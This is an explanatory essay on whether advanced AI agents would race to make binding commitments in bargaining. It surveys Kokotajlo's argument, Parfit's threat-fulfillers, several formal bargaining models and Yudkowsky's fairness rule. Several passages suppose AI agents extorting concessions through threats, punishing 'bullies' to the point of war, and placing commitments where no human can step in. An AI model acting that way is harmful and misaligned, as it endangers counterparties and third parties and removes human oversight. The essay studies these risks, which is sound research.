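# Would advanced agents race to commit? The open questions that would decide it

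## What a commitment race is and what the dispute turns on

A commitment race occurs when each party to a bargain binds itself earlier than it otherwise would because it expects the other to do the same. The danger is that both lock in demands that add up to more than there is to divide. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. People who study advanced AI took it up because AI agents may bargain with one another over high stakes and may bind themselves more easily than people can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, holds that capable agents would not race, while others doubt that anyone has yet worked out, even in theory, how an agent should handle the problem.

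The game of Chicken shows how a player can gain by binding herself to one option. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. If one swerves and the other holds course, the driver who swerved loses 1 point (of pride, say) and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 1,000. Now suppose one driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the other is watching. She can no longer swerve, so he can only choose between losing 1 and losing 1,000. He swerves, and she gains 1. But if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve and they crash.

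### The terms

Throwing out the wheel is a *commitment*, a step that makes an agent unable to depart later from a stated course of action, or worse off if it does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of interactions among many AI systems, defines the word in much the same way. A commitment is *credible* when the other party has good reason to believe that the agent will carry it out. A driver who throws out her wheel in the dark has made a commitment that isn't credible, and she gains nothing because the other driver doesn't know he should swerve. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter an attack, but delays announcing it for a few days and is attacked before then.

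The survey also gives the real case of Perimeter, better known as "Dead Hand", an automated system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership could no longer order one. Taking the decision away from people who might hesitate made retaliation more certain, but it also left little chance of calling off the launch once something had triggered it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* infers that some AI commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives people a motive to hand the decision to a machine.

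When both drivers throw out their wheels, they have made *incompatible demands*, and the crash is the *conflict* that follows when both carry them out. Conflict can be worse than failing to agree. In game theory, the *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no bargain. Two traders who walk away from a sale usually get this outcome and are no worse off than when they started. But two parties who have each promised to punish the other for refusing can end up with far less than they would get at the disagreement point.

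A *strategy* is a player's plan of action, a *payoff* is what the player gets from the result, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in each of which one driver holds course and the other swerves. It also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which both drivers leave the choice to chance. With the payoffs above, each then holds course one time in a thousand. At that rate, holding course and swerving have the same average payoff, so neither driver has a reason to change the odds. The rules don't determine which equilibrium to expect, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. A driver who visibly commits to holding course gives the other a reason to swerve, so each is tempted to commit first.

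### Kokotajlo's argument

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) raised this temptation as a concern about advanced AI. The essay appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and is usually the source of the phrase "commitment race" in the AI literature.

The argument starts with agents that Kokotajlo calls "consequentialists", a word he uses more narrowly than moral philosophers do. These agents choose purely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. If someone makes a believable threat against such an agent, it gives in whenever it expects resisting to be worse, even if the threat was malicious. By the same reasoning, it will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. Kokotajlo therefore calls such agents both cowards and bullies. Concern for their reputation usually restrains them. For example,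 even an agent like this would refuse to give a schoolyard bully its lunch money if doing so would invite more bullying. This restraint weakens when a single encounter has very high stakes or affects few future ones.

When two such agents meet, whichever commits first has great power over the other. It can take most of whatever they are dividing, or extort concessions by threatening harm, unless the victim has already committed never to give in. Kokotajlo adds that repeated dealings need not remove this advantage. He cites the folk theorem, a family of results showing that in a long repeated game a very wide range of divisions can be stable, provided that the players punish departures from them. But the theorem shows only that many divisions are possible. His argument also needs the assumption that the early committer gets to pick among them.

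An agent has good reason to wait before committing, because a commitment made with more knowledge is usually a better one. It also has a reason to hurry, because a commitment already in place can shape the behaviour of agents that learn of it. The agent that commits early gets the advantage, while much of the harm from ill-considered commitments falls on everyone, so each agent commits sooner than would be best for them as a group. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot or pass and let it grow. Both would gain from passing for a long time, but each fears passing just before the other ends the game.

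Some of these early commitments then conflict. In his example, two artificial general intelligences each think for a little while about game theory and rebuild themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable rules for dividing gains, but in many bargains they give different splits. The Nash rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Years later the two agents meet and find themselves locked into all-out war. Neither set out to take more than its due, but a firm resolve to punish and a modest disagreement about fairness are enough to cause the war.

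### What "first" means

What matters in this argument is *logical time*, the order in which agents learn about each other's choices, whether by observation, reasoning or simulation. This can differ from the order in which they act. Suppose that agent A commits on Monday and agent B on Friday. If A worked out on Sunday what B was going to do, and chose its own commitment in response, then B moved first in logical time even though it acted four days later.

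An agent can therefore end up worse off by learning about its counterpart. The longer it thinks about the other agent, the more likely it is to discover a commitment, and an agent of the kind Kokotajlo describes gives way when it does. It may prefer to bind itself before looking. The equivalent in Chicken is to drive blindfolded, because a driver who cannot see the other throw out her steering wheel will not be influenced by it. If she can see his blindfold, putting it on works much like a commitment of his own.

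In the first of Kokotajlo's two sharpest cases, an agent makes itself *updateless*, which means that it follows whatever policy looked best before it learned its present circumstances. He thinks this change is like making many commitments at once, and that agents have strong incentives to make it early. The second case is *acausal bargaining*, in which parties never communicate and deal with each other only by predicting each other's reasoning. He thinks that bluffing is impossible there, because the other parties are in effect watching one's thoughts, and that the pressure to commit before thinking further is constant. A reader who doubts that acausal bargaining will ever matter can set these cases aside. The rest of the argument applies to agents that meet in the ordinary way.

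### How far the argument goes

*The Commitment Races problem* considers several objections, the most natural being that an intelligent agent would see the collision coming and choose a wiser commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the agent may not be so wise when it commits, since the race rewards it for committing early, and that even an agent wiser than its designers can make mistakes they failed to foresee. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the motive to commit early is stronger than the motive to wait. If an agent loses little bargaining power by waiting, a capable agent waits and the reply fails. The essay contains no model for determining which motive is stronger.

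Another objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He answers that some AI agents may be harder to retaliate against than people, and may care less about reputation, partly because they may not believe that they live among other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. He adds that people do threaten and fight each other when no authority governs them. A further objection is that an agent foolish enough to rush into a commitment would be too foolish to do much harm, and he replies only that he hopes so.

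He did not present any of this as established. He opens the essay by describing its claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and says he does not expect disastrous commitments by default. Yet in a note he added in September 2020, he ranks the problem among the most important things to think about. These views are compatible because a modest chance of a very bad outcome can deserve a lot of attention, but they give almost no indication of how large that chance is.

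### Parfit's island

The structure is older than the discussion of AI. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined people who are transparent, so that they cannot deceive one another, and "never self-denying", so that they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. He then asked what would happen if one of them became a *threat-fulfiller*, someone who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. He defined a threat as an announcement that one will do something worse for both sides unless the other side complies. Everyone would believe the threat-fulfiller, so he could demand the largest share of the benefits of any joint project. The others would give it to him because refusing would leave them with less.

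In Parfit's main example, two people share a desert island. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him. The slave can escape by becoming a *threat-ignorer*, someone who ignores threats whatever the cost. The master can see this change and knows that further threats would only hurt himself. Parfit remarks in passing that the master was foolish not to have threatened in advance to disregard any such change. This suggests how a race could start, since each side has a reason to block the other's defences before they are in place. In the story, the master forgets for a moment that his threats no longer work, repeats his usual one over a coconut, is refused, and blows them both up.

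In an appendix to the book, Parfit works out the incentives for a whole population. Each person does better by becoming both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, whatever the others do, but if everyone makes the change, all of them may be worse off than if no one had. A lone threat-fulfiller gains the most, but his advantage shrinks as the others learn to ignore threats, until only the risk of accidents remains. Parfit notes that nobody would gain by changing if one person's change would cause everyone else to make the same change, an exception that matters for agents that resemble one another.

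His people can see more about each other than Kokotajlo's agents can. On the island, this transparency keeps the danger small, because nobody knowingly threatens a person who will ignore him, and the bomb goes off only if someone's memory lapses. The collisions in *The Commitment Races problem* happen because the agents bind themselves before they know about each other. Whether advanced agents would be as transparent to each other as the islanders are is an important factual question.

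### A definition that one can test

A commitment race occurs if agents commit earlier than they would if the other side could not commit. This definition lets an observer decide whether agents are racing without having to infer their motives. The observer can give an agent the same bargaining problem twice, once when both parties can commit and once when only the agent can. If the agent commits sooner when its counterpart can also commit, and the counterpart does the same when the roles are reversed, the two are racing. "Sooner" can refer to rounds of negotiation, the amount of computation an agent has used, or how much it has learned about the other side. The last of these is closest to logical time.

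The definition concerns only haste. A race need not end in a collision, since one agent may commit first and the other give way. Agents can also collide without racing if each takes its time deliberating, commits at the end, and cannot see what the other has done. An agent that commits at once in both versions, perhaps because of a deadline, is not racing.

Ordinary leadership by one party is therefore not a commitment race. A party that alone can bind itself often benefits, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that the ability to commit, if used carefully, generally makes an agent strictly more powerful. But such a leader has no rival to beat, so it can study the situation until the last moment, and there is no opposing commitment for its own to conflict with. The survey introduces the term "commitment race" only when discussing cases where other parties can also make incompatible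 commitments.

Bluffing differs from commitment because a bluffer can still back down. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who announced during a board game that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo played a certain move. Kokotajlo did not comply, and only pride held the friend to his word. Similarly, a driver who shouts that she will never swerve but keeps her hands on the steering wheel can save herself if her bluff fails, while two drivers who have no steering wheels cannot avoid a crash.

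Finally, a commitment race differs from an arms race in that each side gives up options instead of gaining capabilities. A party can win a race to commit without acquiring new weapons. Better weapons do make collisions between commitments more harmful, and they can make a threat more valuable. But a state that has built too many missiles can still decline to fire them, and it may lose that choice if it hands the launch to an automatic system.

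### An illustration with a pie of ten

A hypothetical example with made-up numbers illustrates the incentives. Two agents divide a pie worth 10. If neither commits, they split it evenly. If only one commits, the committer gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both commit, their demands add up to 16, so they can't both be met, and each agent gets minus *c*, where *c* is the damage each suffers. With 0 as the disagreement point, the pie is wasted if *c* is 0, and the agents also hurt each other if *c* is higher. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff first.

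| | Other agent waits | Other agent commits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Agent commits | 8, 2 | −*c*, −*c* |

This is Chicken with different payoffs. It has two unfair equilibria, in each of which one agent commits and gets 8 while the other accepts 2. Neither equilibrium wastes anything, since the agents still divide the whole pie, but each agent prefers the one in which it gets 8.

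The third equilibrium is symmetric and mixed. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent commits. Committing then yields 8(1 − *p*) − *cp* on average, and waiting yields 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 3/(5 + *c*). If *c* is 0, each agent commits with probability 0.6, and both do so 36% of the time. If *c* is 10, the probability falls to 0.2 and collisions to 4%. The average payoff per agent is 3.2 in the first case and 4.4 in the second, against 5 if neither had been able to commit. The ability to commit therefore leaves both agents worse off, but the loss is smaller when collisions are more destructive because the agents then commit less often.

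That comfort depends on each agent correctly estimating how often the other commits. If *c* = 10 again and each agent is 90% sure that the other will wait, each expects 6.2 from committing and 4.7 from waiting, so both commit and they collide every time. In general, an agent commits whenever it puts the other's chance of committing below 3/(5 + *c*), so two agents whose estimates are both below that threshold will collide, even if each believes it is being reasonable. Collisions of the sort Kokotajlo fears require either mistaken beliefs of this kind or commitments made before an agent has formed any useful belief about the other.

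Both agents in the example choose once, at the same moment, so it can show a temptation to commit but not a temptation to hurry. Suppose instead that an agent may commit now or think for another day, that neither has yet committed, and that whoever commits second will see the first commitment and yield, getting 2. A hasty commitment is clumsier, so it brings 7 instead of 8. If the other side cannot commit, the agent takes the extra day and gets 8. If the other side might commit during that day with probability *q*, waiting brings an average of 8(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, which is less than 7 when *q* exceeds one sixth. Above that point the agent commits a day earlier than it would if the other side could not commit, which meets the definition. The reason to hurry disappears if the benefit from thinking is large enough, or the gap between moving first and moving second is small enough.

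### The questions of fact

Several conditions must all hold for advanced agents to race to commit and for the race to do serious damage. Evidence or proof could in principle show whether each one holds.

- When both sides can bind themselves, do sensible bargainers in fact end up in conflict, or does one of them usually yield before any damage is done? The lopsided equilibria above are harmless to the total, so the worry needs some reason why agents would miss them.
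- Do capable agents give way to a commitment merely because they have learned of it? If they refuse unfair demands at a rate that makes such demands unprofitable, committing first gains nothing.
- Would capable agents share a standard of fairness? Refusal protects two agents from each other only if they roughly agree about which demands deserve it.
- Can an agent make a commitment whose content depends on what the other has committed to, and does this let it bind itself early without being rigid? If so, most of the cost of haste goes away.
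- Can agents see and check each other's commitments, and at what price? An early commitment that nobody can verify brings little advantage, but two commitments that stay hidden from each other are the ones most likely to collide.
- Does the gain from committing first grow or shrink as agents become more capable? Better prediction could help an agent to exploit a timid counterpart. It could equally help the agent to foresee a crash.
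- Do commitments made early turn out worse than commitments made after more thought, and do they stay in force once both sides see the damage coming? Agents that can renegotiate at that point may race and still avoid conflict.
- Do agents that owe their behaviour to training, such as language models, respond to incentives in the way the argument assumes? They may hurry to commit where theory gives them no reason to, or fail to hurry where it does.

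## What bargaining theory predicts when both sides can bind themselves

Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by limiting her own choices, because the other side must then meet her terms or go without a deal. He gave an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Miettinen and Perea quote in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2015). A union wants $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that the firm can afford $2 and that any negotiator who comes back with much less is probably incompetent. The officials then cannot accept $1.60 even if they want to, because they would lose control of the members or lose their jobs. Management can see this, so it has a reason to pay $2.

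Only the union binds itself in this story. If the managers have meanwhile sworn to their shareholders never to go above $1.60, there will be a strike that none of the negotiators can stop. Schelling thought the power to attempt such commitments leads to breakdowns of this kind, but he argued from examples. Vincent Crawford built the first formal model in 1982.

### Crawford's model

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates Crawford's model in a slightly simpler form. Two parties divide a pie of size 1. Each announces a demand without knowing her *revoking cost*, the amount she would lose by backing down. If the demands total at most 1, each party gets what she asked for and they share anything left over. Otherwise, each privately learns her revoking cost, then decides whether to stick to her demand or accept the other's offer. The revoking cost is either zero or more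 than the whole pie, so a party who draws the high cost always sticks. If both stick, both get nothing.

Let *h* be the chance of drawing the high cost. For every *h* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the parties make incompatible demands and, with probability *h*², end with nothing. In the equilibrium that Dutta constructs in an earlier draft, each party demands (1 + *h*)/2 of the pie. If *h* is 0.4, each demands 0.7. Both get stuck 16% of the time and lose the pie. Only one gets stuck 48% of the time, and it takes 0.7 and leaves the other 0.3. The other 36% of the time, both back down and split the pie evenly.

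When *h* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Weak commitments make conflict harder to avoid because a party who raises her demand a little gains whenever the other can back down and loses only when both get stuck, which is rare when *h* is low. When *h* is high, raising her demand fails more often, and Crawford found that equilibria without disagreement typically exist.

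### Ellingsen and Miettinen's result

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) reached a starker conclusion. In its model, both parties choose at the same time whether to attempt to commit to a demand or stay flexible. An attempt costs a small amount *c* (in the earlier pie-of-ten example, *c* stood for the damage from a collision). It succeeds with probability *q*, regardless of whether the other party's attempt succeeds. A party whose attempt fails is as flexible as one who never tried, but has lost *c*.

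If one party ends up committed and the other flexible, the committed party gets her demand and the other gets the rest. If both are flexible, they divide the pie in some default way (an even split in the calculations below). If both are committed to incompatible demands, both get nothing.

The argument uses *iterated strict dominance*. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other party does. A sensible party never uses a dominated strategy, so one can cross it out, then cross out whatever is dominated in the smaller game that remains. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) sets out the steps for attempts to commit that never fail. Much the same reasoning works when attempts can fail.

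Commitments to half the pie or less are the first to be ruled out. A party who stays flexible gets half if the other party is also flexible, and whatever the other party leaves if the other is committed. Committing to half or less never gets her more than this, and it reduces her payoff by *c*.

Each party now knows that the other will never commit to half or less, so any two remaining commitments are incompatible. A demand for 0.6 of the pie is as incompatible with the other side's successful commitment as a demand for the whole pie, and it brings in less when the other side's attempt to commit fails. Because that attempt can always fail, demanding everything is strictly better than demanding any smaller share above half.

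The two remaining strategies are to try for everything and to stay flexible. If the second party tries for everything and succeeds, the first gets nothing either way. If the second tries and fails, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, the first gets half the pie by staying flexible, while trying brings the whole pie with probability *q* and half otherwise. Trying therefore adds *q*(1 − *q*)/2 on average when the second party tries, which is more than *c* if *c* is small. If the second party stays flexible, trying adds even more, *q*/2. So trying for everything dominates staying flexible, and it is the only strategy left.

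Both parties therefore try to commit to the whole pie, and they end in conflict whenever both attempts succeed, which has probability *q*².

| | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both attempts succeed, and both get nothing | 81% | 25% |
| One attempt succeeds, and that party takes everything | 18% | 50% |
| Neither succeeds, and they split evenly | 1% | 25% |
| Average share per party, before paying *c* | 0.095 | 0.375 |

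If neither could commit, each would get 0.5.

The result changes if attempts never fail. A party who is certain that the other will commit to everything does better to stay flexible and save *c*, so the last step no longer works. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that three outcomes survive. In two of them one party takes the whole pie, and in the third each party chooses at random whether to commit. With an even default split and *c* at 1% of the pie, each party in the third outcome commits 98% of the time, they collide 96% of the time, and each gets an average of 1% of the pie.

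This result is the strongest formal support for the worry about incompatible commitments. In Chicken, one driver can yield, and conflict requires bad luck or a mistaken belief. Here conflict can occur even when neither party has made a mistake. A party who knew exactly what the other was about to do would still try to claim everything, so better prediction wouldn't prevent conflict. The result requires only that each party is rational and expects the other to reason a step or two ahead. They don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

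Like the pie-of-ten table, though, the model leaves out timing, so its result covers only collisions. A small change adds a motive to hurry. Suppose one party moves first and the other sees whether the attempt to commit succeeded. If it did, the second party gains nothing by committing and yields. With *q* at 0.9, the first mover gets 0.905 on average and the second gets 0.095, before costs. Each party also gets 0.095 when they move together. A party who hurries and only manages a tie therefore does no worse than if she had moved second, and she does much better if she moves first.

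### When conflict does more damage

The last step of the argument depends on two numbers, the first of which is the reliability of commitments, *q*. With an even default split, trying to commit dominates staying flexible only if *c* is less than *q*(1 − *q*)/2. If *c* is 1% of the pie, this holds for values of *q* between about 2% and 98%. Above that range, the other side's attempt fails so rarely that trying to commit against it is no longer worthwhile, and the game becomes Chicken again. Agents that could bind themselves almost perfectly would therefore be outside the range in which theory firmly predicts conflict, although they could still end up in one.

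The other number is the damage that conflict does. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the parties to a conflict lose only the pie. Suppose each also suffers damage *d*. Trying for everything against a rival who is doing the same then adds *q*(1 − *q*)/2 − *q*²*d* to a party's expected payoff, before subtracting *c*. This amount is negative once *d* exceeds about 6% of the pie if *q* is 0.9, or half the pie if *q* is 0.5.

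So the dominance argument works best for disputes in which the parties lose a deal if they fail to agree, and it fails for wars. With *q* = 0.9, if each side loses as much in a collision as the whole pie was worth, an agent gains by trying to commit only if it thinks the chance that the other will try is below about 37%. Kokotajlo worries most about the worst conflicts, and for those the model doesn't determine the outcome, which again depends on what each side expects the other to do.

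### Commitments that fade or that agents can undo

Miettinen and Perea list the assumptions behind the 2008 result. The parties can attempt commitments only before the negotiation starts, the commitments are irreversible, the cost is small, and success is uncertain. The demands are also unconditional, meaning that each party's number stays the same whatever the other has done. Later models relax some of these assumptions, and their predictions differ a good deal.

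*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) assumes that commitments decay at random and that a party whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The parties still begin with incompatible demands, but they reach agreement when one side's commitment decays. The conflict is then a war of attrition, in which the loss comes from delay. The final terms are more equal when commitments decay faster.

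If commitments last for only one round, almost all the waste disappears. In Miettinen and Perea's model, the parties take turns making offers, and before each offer both can commit to a minimum share for that round. The proposer has no reason to commit, because she can offer the responder his minimum and keep the rest. Expecting this, the responder commits to the largest share the proposer will concede. They agree at once, and the responder does slightly better. In a long negotiation where commitment costs are negligible and each round of delay shrinks the amount to be divided by 10%, the responder gets about 53% and the proposer 47%. The model therefore lacks the advantage to moving first that a commitment race requires, and moving first is in fact a disadvantage.

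Parties who bargain repeatedly have another way to avoid conflict. In Pei's model, each agreement sets the default for the next negotiation, so a party who gives in now risks worse terms later. Pei shows that patient parties with low commitment costs can commit to an even split in almost every period. The same model has equilibria with a lot of conflict, so repeated bargaining makes a good outcome possible but not certain. This solution is also unavailable to agents who meet only once, with everything at stake.

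Dutta objects to the 2008 model's account of why commitments fail. In that model, a failed attempt forces a party to back down with a fixed probability, whatever she demanded and whatever the other side does. A severe penalty for retreating could force a party to stick to a demand, but Dutta sees no clear reason why anything would force her to give way. A party who finds that she can retreat with little loss still has a choice, and if she sees the other side retreating, she will prefer to stand firm.

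Real disputes are often more like the one Dutta describes between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. Both sides took public positions before they knew how the public would react. Hazare then drew enormous crowds, so he would have lost his credibility with a very large following if he had retreated, while the government had less to lose. Opinion polls and rallies made it clear how much each side stood to lose, and the government backed down.

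In Dutta's model of such disputes, the outcome depends on which revoking costs are possible. If each cost is either zero or prohibitive, the parties can still end in disagreement, much as in Crawford's model. If the cost can also take any value in between, and both parties learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down, a large demand also makes the other side less willing to concede, because conceding would leave it with little. When both parties face the same cost, the one with the noticeably smaller demand wins whenever anyone backs down, so each wants to demand less than the other, and disagreement never occurs in equilibrium. When their costs are independent, disagreement also disappears as long as high costs are at least as likely as they would be if every value were equally likely.

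*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a later paper by Dutta, extends this to negotiations with no fixed end. Dutta assumes that conceding carries a penalty and finds that parties who are familiar with each other agree at once. Formally, "familiar" means that they never settle into a pattern that both would want to renegotiate. Two AI agents that had never met might not satisfy this condition.

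With more than two parties, the voting rule also matters. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, a wasteful equilibrium always exists when everyone must agree, but none exists under majority rule. A likely reason is that a majority can leave out anyone who has committed to demanding too much.

People also do better than the more pessimistic models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros, with commitments that always held. When both sides could commit at the same time, both tended to commit to an even split. By the late rounds they wasted almost nothing, while pairs who could not commit at all still lost money to rejected offers. The experiment shows people choosing the modest commitments that dominance reasoning eliminates first. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity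 best explain this, and an AI agent might have neither. The experiment also doesn't test the 2008 mechanism, which relies on commitment attempts that sometimes fail.

Conflict is thus a firm prediction only for commitments that last, that nobody can choose to undo, and that fail only by chance. A commitment written into software could meet these conditions if it fails only because of a bug. If it fails because an operator switches it off to avoid the damage ahead, Dutta's models are the better guide, and they are much more optimistic. Evidence about how AI agents' commitments fail would therefore shift the dispute.

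### What agents believe before they meet

Most of these models predict that the parties will play a Nash equilibrium. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, DiGiovanni argues that this is the wrong place to start. Predicting an equilibrium makes sense only if the parties have come to anticipate each other's behavior correctly, and DiGiovanni thinks advanced agents may have a reason not to find out what the other side will do.

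In his example, Alice and Bob each leave the bargaining to a program. Alice registers hers on a trusted server, where Bob can read it before choosing his own. Reading it would help him avoid making an incompatible demand. But Alice may have written her program to demand more if Bob has read it. She might reason that anyone who reads it probably plans to adjust, and is therefore likely to give way. She could get the same effect by watching the server and locking in a high demand as soon as Bob reads her program. Bob has to choose between reading it, which avoids conflict but probably gets him a worse deal, and committing without reading it, which risks conflict for a chance at a better deal.

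Whether Bob should commit blind depends on his beliefs about Alice's program. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the pie is worth 10. If Bob commits blind to 6, he gets 6 if Alice's program leaves room for it and nothing if it doesn't. If he looks, he gets 5 if her program doesn't penalise looking and 3 if it does. If he is sure there is no penalty, committing blind is better on average only if he thinks his demand has more than an 83% chance of fitting hers. If he is sure there is a penalty, a chance above 50% is enough. The rules of the game don't determine which of these beliefs he should hold.

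DiGiovanni argues that even capable agents may have inaccurate beliefs about each other. Theorems show that rational players who learn from each other's past behaviour in a certain way end up in equilibrium. But he replies that the record of that behaviour may come from dealings with lower stakes or more outside control, and that both agents will have changed their views of others since then, so it's unclear how Alice should extrapolate from it. She also can't simply ask what she would do in Bob's place, because there may be several clusters of rational agents that reason differently and can predict accurately only within their own cluster. In response to the claim that behaviour fits equilibrium in practice, he points out that people routinely depart from it even in simple games.

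These answers are most convincing for strangers who meet once with very high stakes, and less convincing for agents that share an underlying model or have a long history of similar deals. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable or even rational, and he doesn't estimate how often agents would choose to stay ignorant. He is also wary of the phrase "commitment race", and he thinks that describing an agent as reasoning as if it moves first is loose shorthand that itself needs explaining.

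His criticism does not refute the 2008 result, because dominance doesn't require accurate beliefs. In that model, a party tries for everything whatever she thinks the other will do. This argument works because her only options are to name a number or stay flexible. Once agents can write programs that react to each other, hardly any strategy is worse than another against every possible opponent, so beliefs matter again. They also matter when a collision does serious damage, for the reason given above.

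An agent has reason to hurry if it believes that its counterpart has not yet committed, may do so soon, and would give way if it learned that the agent had committed first. All three beliefs are necessary, because hurrying is too late if the counterpart has already committed, unnecessary if it never will, and useless if it ignores commitments or refuses to look at them. Two agents that both refuse to look would gain nothing by hurrying, though they could easily make incompatible commitments. Each would hurry only if it wrongly believed that the other was still looking.

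An agent that believes its counterpart decides exactly as it does also has reason to hold back, since rushing to commit would be evidence that the other is rushing too. Parfit noted this exception for people whose characters change together. DiGiovanni warns that agents with the same decision theory may still decide differently, because they may describe the problem differently or attend to different evidence.

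Researchers could measure these beliefs by asking each of two agents, before they bargain, how likely it thinks the other is to commit, to yield to a commitment, or to penalise it for looking, and then comparing the forecasts with what happens. If agents forecast unfamiliar counterparts accurately when the stakes are high, DiGiovanni's case becomes much weaker. Accuracy in low-stakes, repeated games would count for less, since he expects it not to carry over. If agents are confident that others will yield and are often wrong, that would support Kokotajlo's fear of collisions. The most direct evidence would come from offering agents free information about a counterpart before they commit. If they turn it down, and do so more often when they expect a penalty for looking, they are behaving as DiGiovanni's argument predicts.

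## Whether ideal bargainers would agree on what is fair

An agent that expects its counterpart to stand firm has no reason to hurry to commit. Yudkowsky thinks capable agents would stand firm often enough to make a race pointless. If they all recognised one division as fair, and none of them rewarded a larger demand, an agent would gain nothing by committing early to a larger share. This argument requires agents to agree on what is fair as well as stand firm. In Kokotajlo's scenario, two AGIs both stand firm and go to war because they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying.

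### Yudkowsky's rule

The *ultimatum game* is the simplest illustration of the argument. One player demands a share of 10, and the other either accepts the remainder or refuses, in which case both get nothing. *A case for fairness-enforcing irrational behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this game has a Nash equilibrium for every possible split. The problem of choosing among them would remain even if the players were computer programs that draw conclusions about each other, because their interests are directly opposed. Human players often reject an offer of 20%, apparently because they find it unfair, and the post suggests that AIs could settle on a split in a similar way.

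Yudkowsky gave his own version in a reply to Kokotajlo's essay. A responder who thinks 5 is fair accepts any larger demand with a probability slightly below 5 divided by that demand. If the demand is 6, the probability is slightly below 5/6, so the demander expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 and gains nothing by asking for 6 instead of 5. The probability doesn't depend on when the demand was made, so the demander can't get round the rule by committing earlier.

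Refusing every demand above 5 would also make large demands unprofitable, but it would destroy the whole pie whenever the two parties disagreed even slightly. Yudkowsky's responder refuses only as often as needed to make such demands unprofitable. This helps when someone honestly believes that 6 is her fair share. She will demand 6 whatever the responder's rule is, and under Yudkowsky's rule the two of them lose the pie only about one time in six. The table ignores the "slightly below" in his rule.

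| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 91% | 5 | 4.09 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

Small disagreements lose little of the pie, but large ones lose much more. Compared with an even split, the responder bears the entire loss, since the demander averages 5 in every row. The rule removes the profit from a large demand but hardly punishes it, and a demander who is indifferent between asking for 5 and asking for 8 may ask for 8. Refusing more often would give the demander a real reason to ask for less, but more pies would be lost when the demander is sincere.

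The rule is worth having only if enough demanders lower their demands because of it. If a demander will insist on 6 regardless, a responder who always accepts gets 4, and one who follows the rule averages 3.33. If the demander drops to 5 on learning of the rule, the responder gets 5. So the rule leaves the responder better off on average if more than 40% of those who would otherwise demand 6 drop to 5. For those who would otherwise demand 8, the threshold is 20%.

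Suppose each party loses another 10 when the responder refuses, on top of the lost pie. The responder can then accept a demand of 6 about 94% of the time and still leave the demander with an average of 5, because a refusal now hurts the demander more. The joint loss rises from 1.67 to about 1.9 for a demand of 6, and from 3.75 to 5 for a demand of 8.

The rule makes no exception for sincerity, because an exception would give agents a motive to start sincerely believing that a larger share for themselves is fair. The same difficulty arises with a demander that ignores incentives, such as a rock with "9" painted on it. Refusing a rock deters nobody, so the responder may as well take the remaining 1. But if responders yield to rocks, an agent can gain by making itself as unresponsive as a rock. A responder therefore has to judge whether its counterpart was always stubborn or became stubborn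 because responders yield to stubbornness.

Yudkowsky also uses the rule in a story where children solve a puzzle in pairs. One child then sets a dial that divides 12 sweets between them, and the other accepts or refuses the split. Sometimes one child has to do much more of the work, and the two may honestly disagree about what split is fair. A child whose offer is refused knows that she isn't being punished, because the other child is only following the rule. With practice, the children develop a shared idea of fairness and refuse less often.

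Strangers who meet once over something important don't get that practice. It's also unclear whether an agent should change its idea of fairness because others keep rejecting it. If it does, a counterpart can refuse offers just to shift that idea in its own favor.

### Two respectable standards that disagree

Parties in the same position can easily agree that an even split of a sum of money is fair. When their positions differ, two reasonable agents can disagree about what is fair, as the theory of bargaining solutions shows.

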